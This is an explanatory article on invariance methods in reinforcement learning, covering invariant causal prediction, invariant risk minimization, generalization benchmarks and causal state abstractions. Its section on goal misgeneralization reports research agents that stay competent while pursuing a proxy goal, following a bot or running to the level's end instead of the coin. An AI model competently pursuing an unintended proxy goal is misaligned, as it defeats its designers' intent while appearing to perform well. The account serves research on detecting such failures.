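# Invariance principles for reinforcement learning policies and state representations

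## What does it mean for an agent to rely on something that stays the same across environments?

Invariance principles in reinforcement learning are rules for deciding which features of the world an agent should act on. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent can collect plenty of reward by following a feature that merely coincides with success, such as the colour of a key, and then do badly when the two no longer coincide. Invariance methods compare several training settings and keep the features that have the same connection with reward, or with what happens next, in all of them. The methods come from statistics and causal inference, and by 2020 researchers were adapting them to agents.

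### States, rewards and environments

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write as the discounted sum of rewards

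$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent often receives an observation instead of the state. For example, a robot gets camera images and has to work out from them where things are. A representation is a learned function that turns the observation into the features the policy uses.

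An environment here is one setting that supplies data, with its own appearance or dynamics. It may contain many levels, which are single instances of the task, such as individual mazes. The contextual MDP, a family of decision processes indexed by something fixed for the episode, formalises this. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) gives a simple example in which a robot in a grid of rooms must fetch a key, open a door with it and walk to a goal. In the training environments the keys are red or green. A policy trained by standard methods does well with those colours but much worse with others, such as grey. Key colour is a distractor, a part of the observation with no bearing on the task. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts reward in training without causing it.

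### Failing at the task and pursuing the wrong thing

An agent can earn low return in a new environment because it can no longer act competently or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures with one agent, which moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map and does nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles as skilfully as before but follows the bot and accumulates negative reward. It could have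 noticed that the order was wrong, since its observations include its past reward.

The second failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal (follow the bot) that earned as much reward in training as the intended goal (visit the spheres in order). There was no error in the reward, which the agent received only for correct visits. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already formalized the distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and shown it in a platform game where agents ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. Under their criterion, the goal has misgeneralized if the true reward is low and the agent's path is better explained as the pursuit of some reward function than as the output of a fixed, unoptimized rule. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still have the abilities the intended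 goal requires, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

Competence can make goal misgeneralization more harmful. In the sphere world, an agent acting at random usually scores 0 or 1, well above an agent that faithfully follows the anti-expert. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world changes and one that predicts reward. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it also lets the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

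### Causes keep their relation to reward

In this literature, the reason some features are safer to rely on than others is causal. If a reward depends directly on certain variables, altering other things in the world does not change the probability of that reward given those variables, as long as the reward rule itself stays the same. Sonar and colleagues call this the modularity principle. In their task involving keys, the reward at each step depends on the robot's state, the goal's position and the action taken, so repainting the keys does not change that relation.

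*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this property to search for causes, in a procedure called invariant causal prediction. The procedure takes data from several environments, a target variable and a list of candidate predictors. For each subset of the candidates, it tests whether the target, given that subset, behaves the same way in every environment. In the linear version, it tests whether one set of coefficients leaves errors with the same distribution in every environment. Several subsets may pass, and the procedure returns only the variables that all of them share. Under its assumptions, these variables are direct causes of the target with high probability. The user doesn't need to know what changed between environments, only that nothing acted directly on the target. The procedure is designed to be cautious. For example, if the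 environments are all identical, the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no causes.

Testing subsets is hopeless when the inputs are pixels, because no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore proposed to learn the features as well. Their method looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ on top of it that solve

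$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ here means the prediction error in environment $e$ (and has nothing to do with reward). The constraint carries the idea: one and the same predictor must be the best possible use of the features in each environment taken separately. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual losses, the best predictor is a conditional expectation, so the constraint amounts to requiring that the expected target given the features be equal across environments. Solving this exactly is hard, and in practice the method adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the predictor would lower the error in some environment.

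### The star and the lamp

A game with two doors illustrates the difference these constraints make. A host paints a star on one door at random, then puts a prize behind the starred door 80% of the time and behind the other door 20% of the time. The host then hangs a lamp over one of the doors, choosing the prize door 95% of the time in environment 1 and 75% of the time in environment 2. The star helps determine where the prize goes, while the lamp's position is a consequence of where the prize went, and how the host places the lamp may change.

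| Rule | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Equal mix of 1 and 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the star | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the lamp | 95% | 75% | 85% | 10% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A learner that can use only one cue, and that trains on an equal mix of data from the first two environments, picks the lamp because it is right 85% of the time in that mix, while the star is right 80% of the time. In environment 3, following the lamp finds the prize only 10% of the time. A test for a stable success rate would keep the star and reject the lamp, whose success rate differed by 20 points between the two training environments. Pooling the data hid this change. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together for this reason.

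The pooled learner does no better when it can use both cues. Suppose the lamp depends only on where the prize is. Then, when the star and lamp disagree, the lamp is right about 83% of the time in environment 1, 43% in environment 2, and 59% in the pooled data. So the learner follows the lamp whenever they disagree and makes exactly the same choices as before.

Stability across environments is not enough, because an agent that guesses is as stable as one that relies on the star. Invariant risk minimization addresses this by choosing the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy its invariance constraint. Invariant causal prediction would select no cue here, because it keeps only the cues shared by every subset that passes its test, and the empty subset also passes.

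Whether the lamp satisfies the constraint also depends on what the learner has to output. If the learner only names a door, then "choose the lamp door" is the best use of the lamp in both training environments, because 95% and 75% are both above one half, and the lamp satisfies the constraint. If the learner has to state how likely the prize is to be there, the best answer differs between the two environments, and the lamp fails the constraint. An agent's policy outputs actions, so imposing invariance directly on the policy can fail to exclude cues like the lamp.

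Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with almost the same structure on images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicts a two-valued label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, where the correlation is reversed. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below a model that saw only grey images (73.5% and 73.0%).

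This result depends on the colour's reliability varying between the training environments. If the lamp were right 95% of the time in both, it would pass the test and predict better than the star. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and builds its training sets so that the shortcuts differ in strength between them. More generally, a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The number of environments also matters. For a linear model, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the method recovers the invariant predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. With fewer, a predictor built entirely on spurious features can have lower training error than the invariant one,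 and its accuracy falls to almost zero when the correlations reverse.

The method has a weaker record outside such constructed cases. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the method's inventors, calls the evidence that it outperforms ordinary training limited. He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization problem and to how little information a single label carries about which mechanism produced it. The digit experiment is best read as showing that the principle can work when its assumptions hold.

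### What sequential decisions add

The door game is simpler than reinforcement learning because it ends after one step and the learner's choices don't affect the data it sees.

An agent's policy determines which states it visits, so it can create a spurious cue that the designer never put in the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end, for a reward of +1, or −1 at the wrong goal. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can rely on its location instead. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Return dropped sharply because agents went to the goal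 they had learned to associate with their new path. The reward rule had not changed, and every position the ice forced on them was reachable in the original maze.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows this error in a corridor task where the agent must pick up a key at one end and open a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key, so during training it has the key whenever it is close to the door. If it is then started beside the door without the key, it still heads straight for the door. It has learned the reward that follows when its usual policy brings it to that spot, which differs from the reward that follows when it is placed there. Training on data from several policies weakens such habits because location no longer reliably indicates whether the agent has the key. The different policies play the same role here as the different environments in the lamp example. Suau also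 found, in three simple tasks, that agents whose updates used the advantage coped with unusual routes, while agents whose updates used raw action values did not. The advantage is a standard measure of how much better an action turned out than the average for situations the agent represents alike.

A related problem arises with data from other people's decisions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who treat patients aggressively when they sense a severe condition that the records do not show. Aggressive treatment is then associated with bad outcomes in the records, even if it helps.

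Rewards also arrive late, so an agent needs to keep features that affect reward only indirectly. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of environments that look different but share the same hidden states and dynamics. Its example is CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but the return also depends on the velocities, because they determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later. An agent that kept only the direct causes of reward would discard the velocities and be unable to balance the pole. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep all the ancestors of reward in the causal graph, meaning its direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. The key in the coloured-key task is also an ancestor of reward,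 because it has no direct effect on the reward at the goal but the robot can't get through the door without it.

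## How is generalization to unseen environments defined and measured?

Researchers test an agent in settings it did not train in to check whether it relies on the right features. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the many versions of this test a common definition based on the contextual MDP.

In a contextual MDP, the simulator picks a context $c$ from a set $C$ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect what the agent observes, how the world responds to actions, where the episode begins and what earns reward, but the available actions stay the same. In a maze game, the context might be a seed, the number from which a program generates the maze. In a robot simulation, it might be physical quantities such as friction and mass. The agent may or may not observe the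 context.

A test of generalization needs two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. Let $G_c(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Its average over a set of contexts $C'$ is

$$J(\pi, C') = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \,\mid\, c \in C')}\,[\,G_c(\pi)\,],$$

where $p$ is the probability with which the simulator picks each context. The learner interacts only with the training contexts, and the aim is to make $J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$ as high as possible. This is zero-shot generalization: the agent gets no further training in the test contexts, although a policy with memory may adjust within an episode. The generalization gap is

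$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

### A worse agent can have a smaller gap

Suppose a game pays 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise.

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Random actions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Agent B has a quarter of A's gap but completes far fewer unseen levels, and random play has no gap. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. A small network trained on 16,000 levels solved 89.24% of its training levels and 87.58% of unseen ones, a gap of 1.66 points. A deeper network trained on 4,000 levels solved 97.70% and 95.87%, a gap of 1.83 points. The small network has the narrower gap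 but fails about three times as often on unseen levels.

Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents by test return first. They would use the gap between training and test return to break ties, or when a user mainly needs assurance that performance will not fall far below its training level.

Neither number shows how well an agent would do by chance. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports this chance score for eight games from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In heist, a maze game with locked doors, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play averaged 3.15 on the same unseen levels. The trained agents therefore showed no measurable transfer, although the gap of 3.94 on its own looks like partial transfer.

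Scores also depend on how the evaluator picks actions. A trained policy usually outputs a probability for each action, and the evaluator can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In miner, another of the games, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked eleven earlier Procgen codebases that test on held-out levels and found that nine never explicitly set the selection rule at the point of evaluation.

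Random play gives a lower reference point for an agent's return, and the best achievable return in each context gives an upper one. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the optimality gap, which is the average difference between that best return and the agent's return across contexts. When the best return is unknown, the paper estimates it by training a specialist agent on each context. In a test on the pole-balancing task CartPole with 64 pole lengths, one agent trained on all the lengths scored at least 30 points below the specialists and finished around 40% fewer episodes. Because the agent had trained on these lengths, subtracting test return from training return would not have revealed the shortfall.

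### What can change, and what invariance covers

Contexts can differ in four ways, and a self-driving car can meet all of them.

| What changes | Example | Does an invariance assumption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Weather and lighting | Yes, if the underlying task is the same |
| Dynamics | Road surface | Only relations that the change leaves alone |
| Starting state | A new part of town | The relations hold, but the agent must have learned what to do there |
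| Reward | A new destination | No, unless the agent can observe the goal |

Generalization is easiest when environments differ only in appearance. If the same hidden states and rules lie behind every camera image, a policy that recovers the hidden state can act as it did in training. The block MDPs of the previous section formalize this case.

Changes in dynamics are harder because the best action may change. In an example from Benjamins and colleagues, the same action from the same state leads to a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another. No rule based only on the state can choose correctly in both. They prove that, in general, a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy takes the context as an input. An invariance method then has to look for something other than a fixed rule for acting, such as a law of motion that includes friction as an input.

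An agent can fail from a new starting state because it lacks relevant experience, even when the rules have not changed, as Suau's agent did in the corridor task when placed beside the door without the key. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) separate new starts that the agent could have reached during training from those it could not. They trained agents from 40 starting states in a small world of four rooms. One test set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached those states during training. The other also moved the doorways, which the agent had no way to do. Agents that spent longer exploring did better on both sets, while their training return hardly changed. The improvement on the reachable set is expected in theory, since a policy that is optimal in every reachable state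 is also optimal from a reachable new start. There is no such guarantee for the unreachable set, and Weltevrede and colleagues think the likely cause of that improvement is that the agents learned better features.

Invariance methods usually assume that the same features lead to the same reward in every environment. A change in the reward rule breaks this assumption. But if the agent observes the destination, the rule "reward for reaching the displayed destination" can stay the same everywhere, even when the destination changes.

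Test suites cover these four kinds of change unevenly. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 42 vary the state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. They say this is partly because it is easier to redraw or rearrange a scene than to build an adjustable physics engine.

### Inside the range, outside it, and new combinations

How far the test contexts lie from the training ones also matters. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, either friction or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 during training while the other stays at 1.

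- Friction 0.7 with gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies within what the agent trained on.
- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination (they call this combinatorial interpolation). The agent has met both values, but never together.
- Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range.

Benjamins and colleagues ran such a test on CartPole, varying the pole's length and the time between control updates. Agents did fairly well inside the training range, and when that range was broad they also coped with large areas outside it. No agent handled new combinations reliably.

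How hard an unseen environment is depends partly on which features the agent has learned to ignore. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to an unseen category, such as a new colour scheme, as the hardest case for an ordinary learner. But if the robot in the coloured-key task has learned to ignore colour, a grey key is no harder than a red one, even in new combinations with other familiar features. This works only for features the agent doesn't need for its task. A pole-balancing agent must account for the pole's length, so it needs a relation between length and motion that still holds for longer poles, which stability over the training lengths does not guarantee.

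### CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun was an early attempt to measure overfitting in reinforcement learning with separate training and test levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

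| Training levels | Small network, training / test | Deeper network, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 / 66.79 | 99.39 / 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 / 72.51 | 97.71 / 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 / 78.35 | 97.70 / 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 / 87.58 | 98.04 / 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 / 90.04 | 98.11 / 98.29 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks did almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of unseen ones. The number of training levels needed to generalize depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only its surroundings, the deeper network still had a gap of almost 12 points between training and test performance after training on 16,000 levels.

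Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. A seed determines each level's layout, artwork and placement of objects and enemies. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and is tested on the full range of levels. In their experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small only because the agent did badly on both sets.

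Both versions of the test are still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the 200 easy levels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels and reports that a penalty favouring simpler functions improved generalization in four games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls maze and heist the hardest games in the suite for generalization, and describes most earlier progress on them as minor improvements over a random walk. In that study, agents trained to imitate demonstrations by ordinary experts nearly reached the maximum score on training mazes, but their score on unseen mazes fell slightly as training continued. The researchers hid part of the task from other experts so that they had to explore, and agents that imitated these experts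 kept improving on unseen mazes.

Keshari's results are also mixed. After 8 million training steps, agents clearly beat random play on unseen levels in five of the eight games. This is less training than is standard, but the heist result also held at 25 million steps.

### Suites that change the picture or the physics

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Several benchmarks keep its physics but change what the camera shows, so a drop in return comes from perception. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced one in which agents train against a single fixed background and are then tested with random colours or natural videos, each at an easy and a hard setting. The easy video test leaves the ground visible, while the hard one covers it too (*StarWM*, 2026). According to *Stabilizing Deep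 Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), researchers already considered the easy colour test solved by then, but the hard video test still left room for improvement. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) tested a wider range of graphics and found that the representation-learning methods of the time did not generalize well across it.

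*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added three distractions that researchers can adjust separately or combine: background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. One of the best methods tested averaged 820 points without distractions, 343 with mild moving distractions and 103 at the medium setting, which was barely better than the score of an agent whose camera pointed backwards. The distractions also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. At the medium setting, the same method kept 52% of its original score with only the moving camera, 91% with only changing colours and 83% with only background videos. Multiplying these gives 39%, but the method kept only 13% with all three. An agent that could recover the robot's state from any of these images would have lost almost nothing.

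These suites directly test whether an agent can handle irrelevant variation in appearance. They are weaker tests of whether it will ignore a spurious cue, because the videos and colours are random and don't predict reward.

Tests with visual distractions remain standard in 2026, usually in stricter forms. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) scores agents on background videos held out from training. *VIGOR* (2026) trains agents on clean images only, then tests them on seven kinds of distraction at two difficulties, and on robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. Tasks without distractions no longer separate good methods well. *TaskSense* (2026) equals DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose agent, on the ordinary suite, but does substantially better when natural scenes move behind the robot.

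Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library for testing how agents handle changes in dynamics. It lets users adjust 145 features of familiar tasks, of which 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. In one experiment, they trained an agent to swing up a pendulum under default settings, then varied one feature at a time. The agent coped with new starting angles and speeds but often failed when gravity or the pendulum's length changed. Part of the drop in performance may be unavoidable, since some settings make the task harder for any agent.

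CARL also lets researchers test whether telling the agent its context helps. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) found that the effect depends on the task. Telling the agent the engine power of a car that had to climb a hill raised its cumulative training score from 1,722 to 1,104,599. Telling it the body mass of a four-legged robot lowered the score from 57,552 to −20,673. An agent that learned to infer the context from its recent experience beat the uninformed agent on both tasks.

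### The argument over procedural generation

Kirk and colleagues argue that suites like Procgen, in which a seed determines everything about a level, make poor benchmarks on their own. Two seeds may produce levels that differ in layout, artwork and enemies at once, so when an agent fails, researchers can't tell which difference was responsible. The only meaningful design choice is how many levels to train on. Researchers can't hold friction fixed while changing gravity, or confirm that a test level contains a new combination of factors. A method that solves one specific problem, such as ignoring colour, may barely change the overall score.

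Invariance methods also need the spurious cue's reliability to differ between training environments, as the lamp's did in the door game. Randomly splitting a large set of seeds into two groups won't create that difference, because any cue will be about equally reliable in both.

Kirk and colleagues accept that procedural generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of situations, and this variety exposes memorization. In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Kirk and colleagues would like testing on held-out seeds to become standard throughout reinforcement learning. In their preferred design, the researcher controls the factors under study and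 a generator fills in the details. MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon levels, already works this way.

### Test return does not identify the goal

Better control of the contexts would not by itself show which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the only reward comes from the coin, which is always at the far right, so an agent that learned to reach the coin and one that learned to reach the right-hand end would behave alike in every training and test level. The deeper network's 97.77% on unseen levels is good evidence that it can cross unfamiliar terrain, but it would have scored the same with either goal. More levels from the same generator would not distinguish the two goals, because the coin is in the same place in all of them.

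Telling the proxy goal from the intended goal requires a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy earns less true reward. Langosco and colleagues created such levels by moving the coin. If a test set contains only a few of them, the average score can hide the difference. Suppose the coin is off the agent's usual route in 2% of test levels, and two equally skilled agents each reach their own goal 98% of the time. The agent that pursues the coin scores 98%. The agent that runs to the right misses every relocated coin and scores about 96%, which looks like a small difference in skill. On the levels with relocated coins alone, the first agent would score 98% and the second 0%.

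## Can invariance across environments find the state variables that matter?

Testing an agent on unseen levels can show that it relied on the wrong features, but only after training. Zhang and colleagues try to find the right features during training, by comparing environments that look different but work in the same way. In their example, a robot that washes dishes needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but the kitchen's wallpaper doesn't affect the task. If the robot trains in several kitchens with different wallpaper, it should be able to learn from the data that it can ignore the wallpaper.

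### What the environments have to share

A block MDP has finitely many hidden states and actions, and possibly infinitely many observations. Transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ govern the next hidden state, and a reward function $R$ determines the reward. An emission function $q(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of each observation $x$ in hidden state $s$. The defining assumption is that no two hidden states can produce the same observation. The observations therefore fall into blocks, one for each hidden state, and an ideal representation would map every observation to the hidden state that produced it.

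Much of the theory concerns a single environment, where the agent must learn this map from experience. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data needed by the best-known methods grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, which can be far smaller than the number of possible observations. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the problem assuming that random exploration covers the observations and that the hidden states differ enough for data to separate them. However, learning to read images of one kitchen doesn't guarantee that the robot can read images of another.

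Zhang and colleagues give each environment $e$ its own emission function $q_e$, while the hidden states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function stay the same. They also require that an image never stands for different hidden states in different environments. Without this requirement, some errors would be unavoidable. If the same image showed a situation worth 10 points in one environment and 0 in another, any single estimate of its value would be wrong by at least 5 points on average across the two.

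The reward function has no environment index, so the method assumes that the same function applies in every environment. The method's results help with the designer's aims only if that is the reward function the designer intended. Comparing environments can show what the reward depends on, but it can't show that the function rewards the wrong thing.

Shared hidden states don't guarantee success in a new environment either, because a new emission function could map them to completely unfamiliar observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore focus on emission functions that share some structure. In the simplest case, the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the hidden state and the rest of which are irrelevant.

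This case needs additional assumptions about causes. A variable can affect only the reward at the same step and the variables at the next step. Given the current observation and action, the next values of different variables must be independent, which would fail if, for example, one coin flip set two variables at once. Each environment must also arise from an intervention that fixes the value of a single variable or changes how that value is generated.

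### Why the causes of reward are not enough

The aim is a representation $\phi$ that merges observations only when the difference between them has no effect on reward or on later features. The technical name is a model-irrelevance state abstraction. Whenever $\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2)$, it must satisfy, for every action $a$ and every feature value $z$,

$$R(x_1, a) = R(x_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{x' \in \phi^{-1}(z)} P(x' \mid x_1, a) = \sum_{x' \in \phi^{-1}(z)} P(x' \mid x_2, a).$$

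The sums add up the chances of reaching any observation with features $z$. Grouping observations by these two conditions gives a bisimulation relation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, keeping all the causal ancestors of reward gives such a representation in every environment. Every cause of an ancestor is itself an ancestor, so the next values of the kept variables depend only on their current values and the action. Intervening on any other variable does not change that relation. The direct causes of reward can have causes outside their own set, which is why the CartPole agent also needs the velocities.

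A representation that keeps every variable, including the wallpaper, also satisfies this definition within each environment, because it never merges two observations. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), also compares observations across environments. Two observations with the same features must lead to the same distribution of next features, even if one comes from kitchen A and the other from kitchen B. If the irrelevant variables change differently in the two kitchens, a representation that keeps them violates this condition, while one that keeps only the ancestors satisfies it. Every environment then reduces to the same smaller decision process, and a policy that is optimal in that process is optimal in all of them.

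*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies invariance to each state variable separately. Even among relevant variables, a learned model may use one to predict another that it doesn't affect, so the method looks for the variables needed to predict each one.

### Searching backwards from the reward

The theorem describes the variables to keep but doesn't find them. For that, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction, the subset test described earlier, again and again:

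1. Collect transitions from every training environment and label each with its environment.
2. Search for the variables that directly cause the reward, and keep them.
3. For each variable just kept, search for the current variables that cause its next value, and keep those too.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing new.

In CartPole, step 2 should return the position and angle, and step 3 should add the velocities. (The actual algorithm handles only linear relationships, which CartPole's physics follows only approximately.)

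The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables because each search may have to test every subset of them. There are about a million subsets with 20 variables and about a billion with 30. Repeated searches also create more chances for error, so the algorithm divides its allowed error rate by the number of variables. With 20 variables and an overall rate of 5%, the allowed rate for each search is 0.25%.

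The choice of training environments creates a more basic difficulty. The block MDP requires environments to differ only in irrelevant variables. If the agent also visits the hidden states equally often in each environment, the reward has the same distribution in all of them, and invariant causal prediction returns no causes, just as it does when the environments are identical. Identifying the reward's ancestors requires intervening on them in some environments, for instance by fixing the angle of a robot's joint, but this changes the dynamics that the environments are supposed to share.

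The 2020 paper's appendix allows interventions only on variables that are not ancestors of reward. Lyle also lets training environments include interventions on ancestors, which help identify the right variables even though they break the block MDP's assumptions. The agent can then learn its values in environments that satisfy those assumptions. The guarantee covers only test environments in which irrelevant variables change.

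Too little variation among the irrelevant variables is also a problem. If every training kitchen has the same wallpaper, a representation that includes the wallpaper meets all the conditions during training but may violate them when the wallpaper changes. Both papers use a constant variable like this to prove that insufficient interventions can fail to determine which variables matter.

### Learning the variables from images

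Images don't arrive as lists of meaningful variables, so Zhang and colleagues also propose a method based on neural networks. It is known as MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction. It trains on at least two environments and minimizes

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi(x))),$$

where the weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the importance of the last two terms.

The term $J_D$ measures the error in predicting the next observation:

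$$J_D = \sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D\big(f_s(a, \phi(x)),\, f_\eta^e(a, \psi^e(x))\big) - x'\right)^2\right].$$

The shared encoder $\phi$ extracts features that should mean the same thing in every environment, and the shared dynamics model $f_s$ predicts how they will change. A separate encoder $\psi^e$ and dynamics model $f_\eta^e$ for each environment model everything else, such as the background. The decoder $D$ combines both predictions into an image, so the method can reconstruct the background without putting it in the shared features.

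The term $J_R$ is the squared error of a model that predicts reward from the shared features before and after an action. The environment-specific features don't enter this model, which pushes the encoder to put whatever determines reward into $\phi$.

The terms so far don't stop $\phi$ from also encoding the wallpaper, which the last term is meant to prevent. A classifier $C$ learns to identify the environment from the shared features, while the encoder learns to make the classifier's prediction as uncertain as possible, as measured by the entropy $H$. With two environments, the entropy is highest when the classifier gives each a probability of 50%. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the encoder.

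### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the linear algorithm on a process with three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \epsilon_1^e, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \epsilon_2^e, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \epsilon_3^e.$$

The reward was a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ was a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$ and affected nothing. The three training environments varied the noise on all three variables. The algorithm correctly selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. When the researchers forced $x_3$ to new values, a linear predictor that used only the selected variables had no generalization error, but the error of a predictor that used all three grew with the size of the change. Even a weight of 0.01 on an irrelevant variable shifts the prediction by 10 when that variable is forced to 1,000.

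The image experiments used Cheetah Run, a simulated task in which a two-legged figure learns to run. In one test, the environments differed in background colour, with two colours for training and two new ones for evaluation. Over 10 random seeds, MISA predicted what would happen against the new backgrounds with lower error than a model that pooled the same two training environments without encouraging invariance. When MISA trained on only one environment, its features appeared to include the background, since nothing in the data showed that it was irrelevant. Invariant risk minimization started with a much higher error, improved very slowly and was hard to tune.

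In another test, the environments differed in camera angle. An expert with access to the cheetah's internal state supplied demonstrations, which the researchers rendered from two angles. They then measured how well a learner predicted the expert's actions when given views from a third angle. Errors rose during training for every method, but much more slowly for MISA than for learners trained on one environment or on pooled data.

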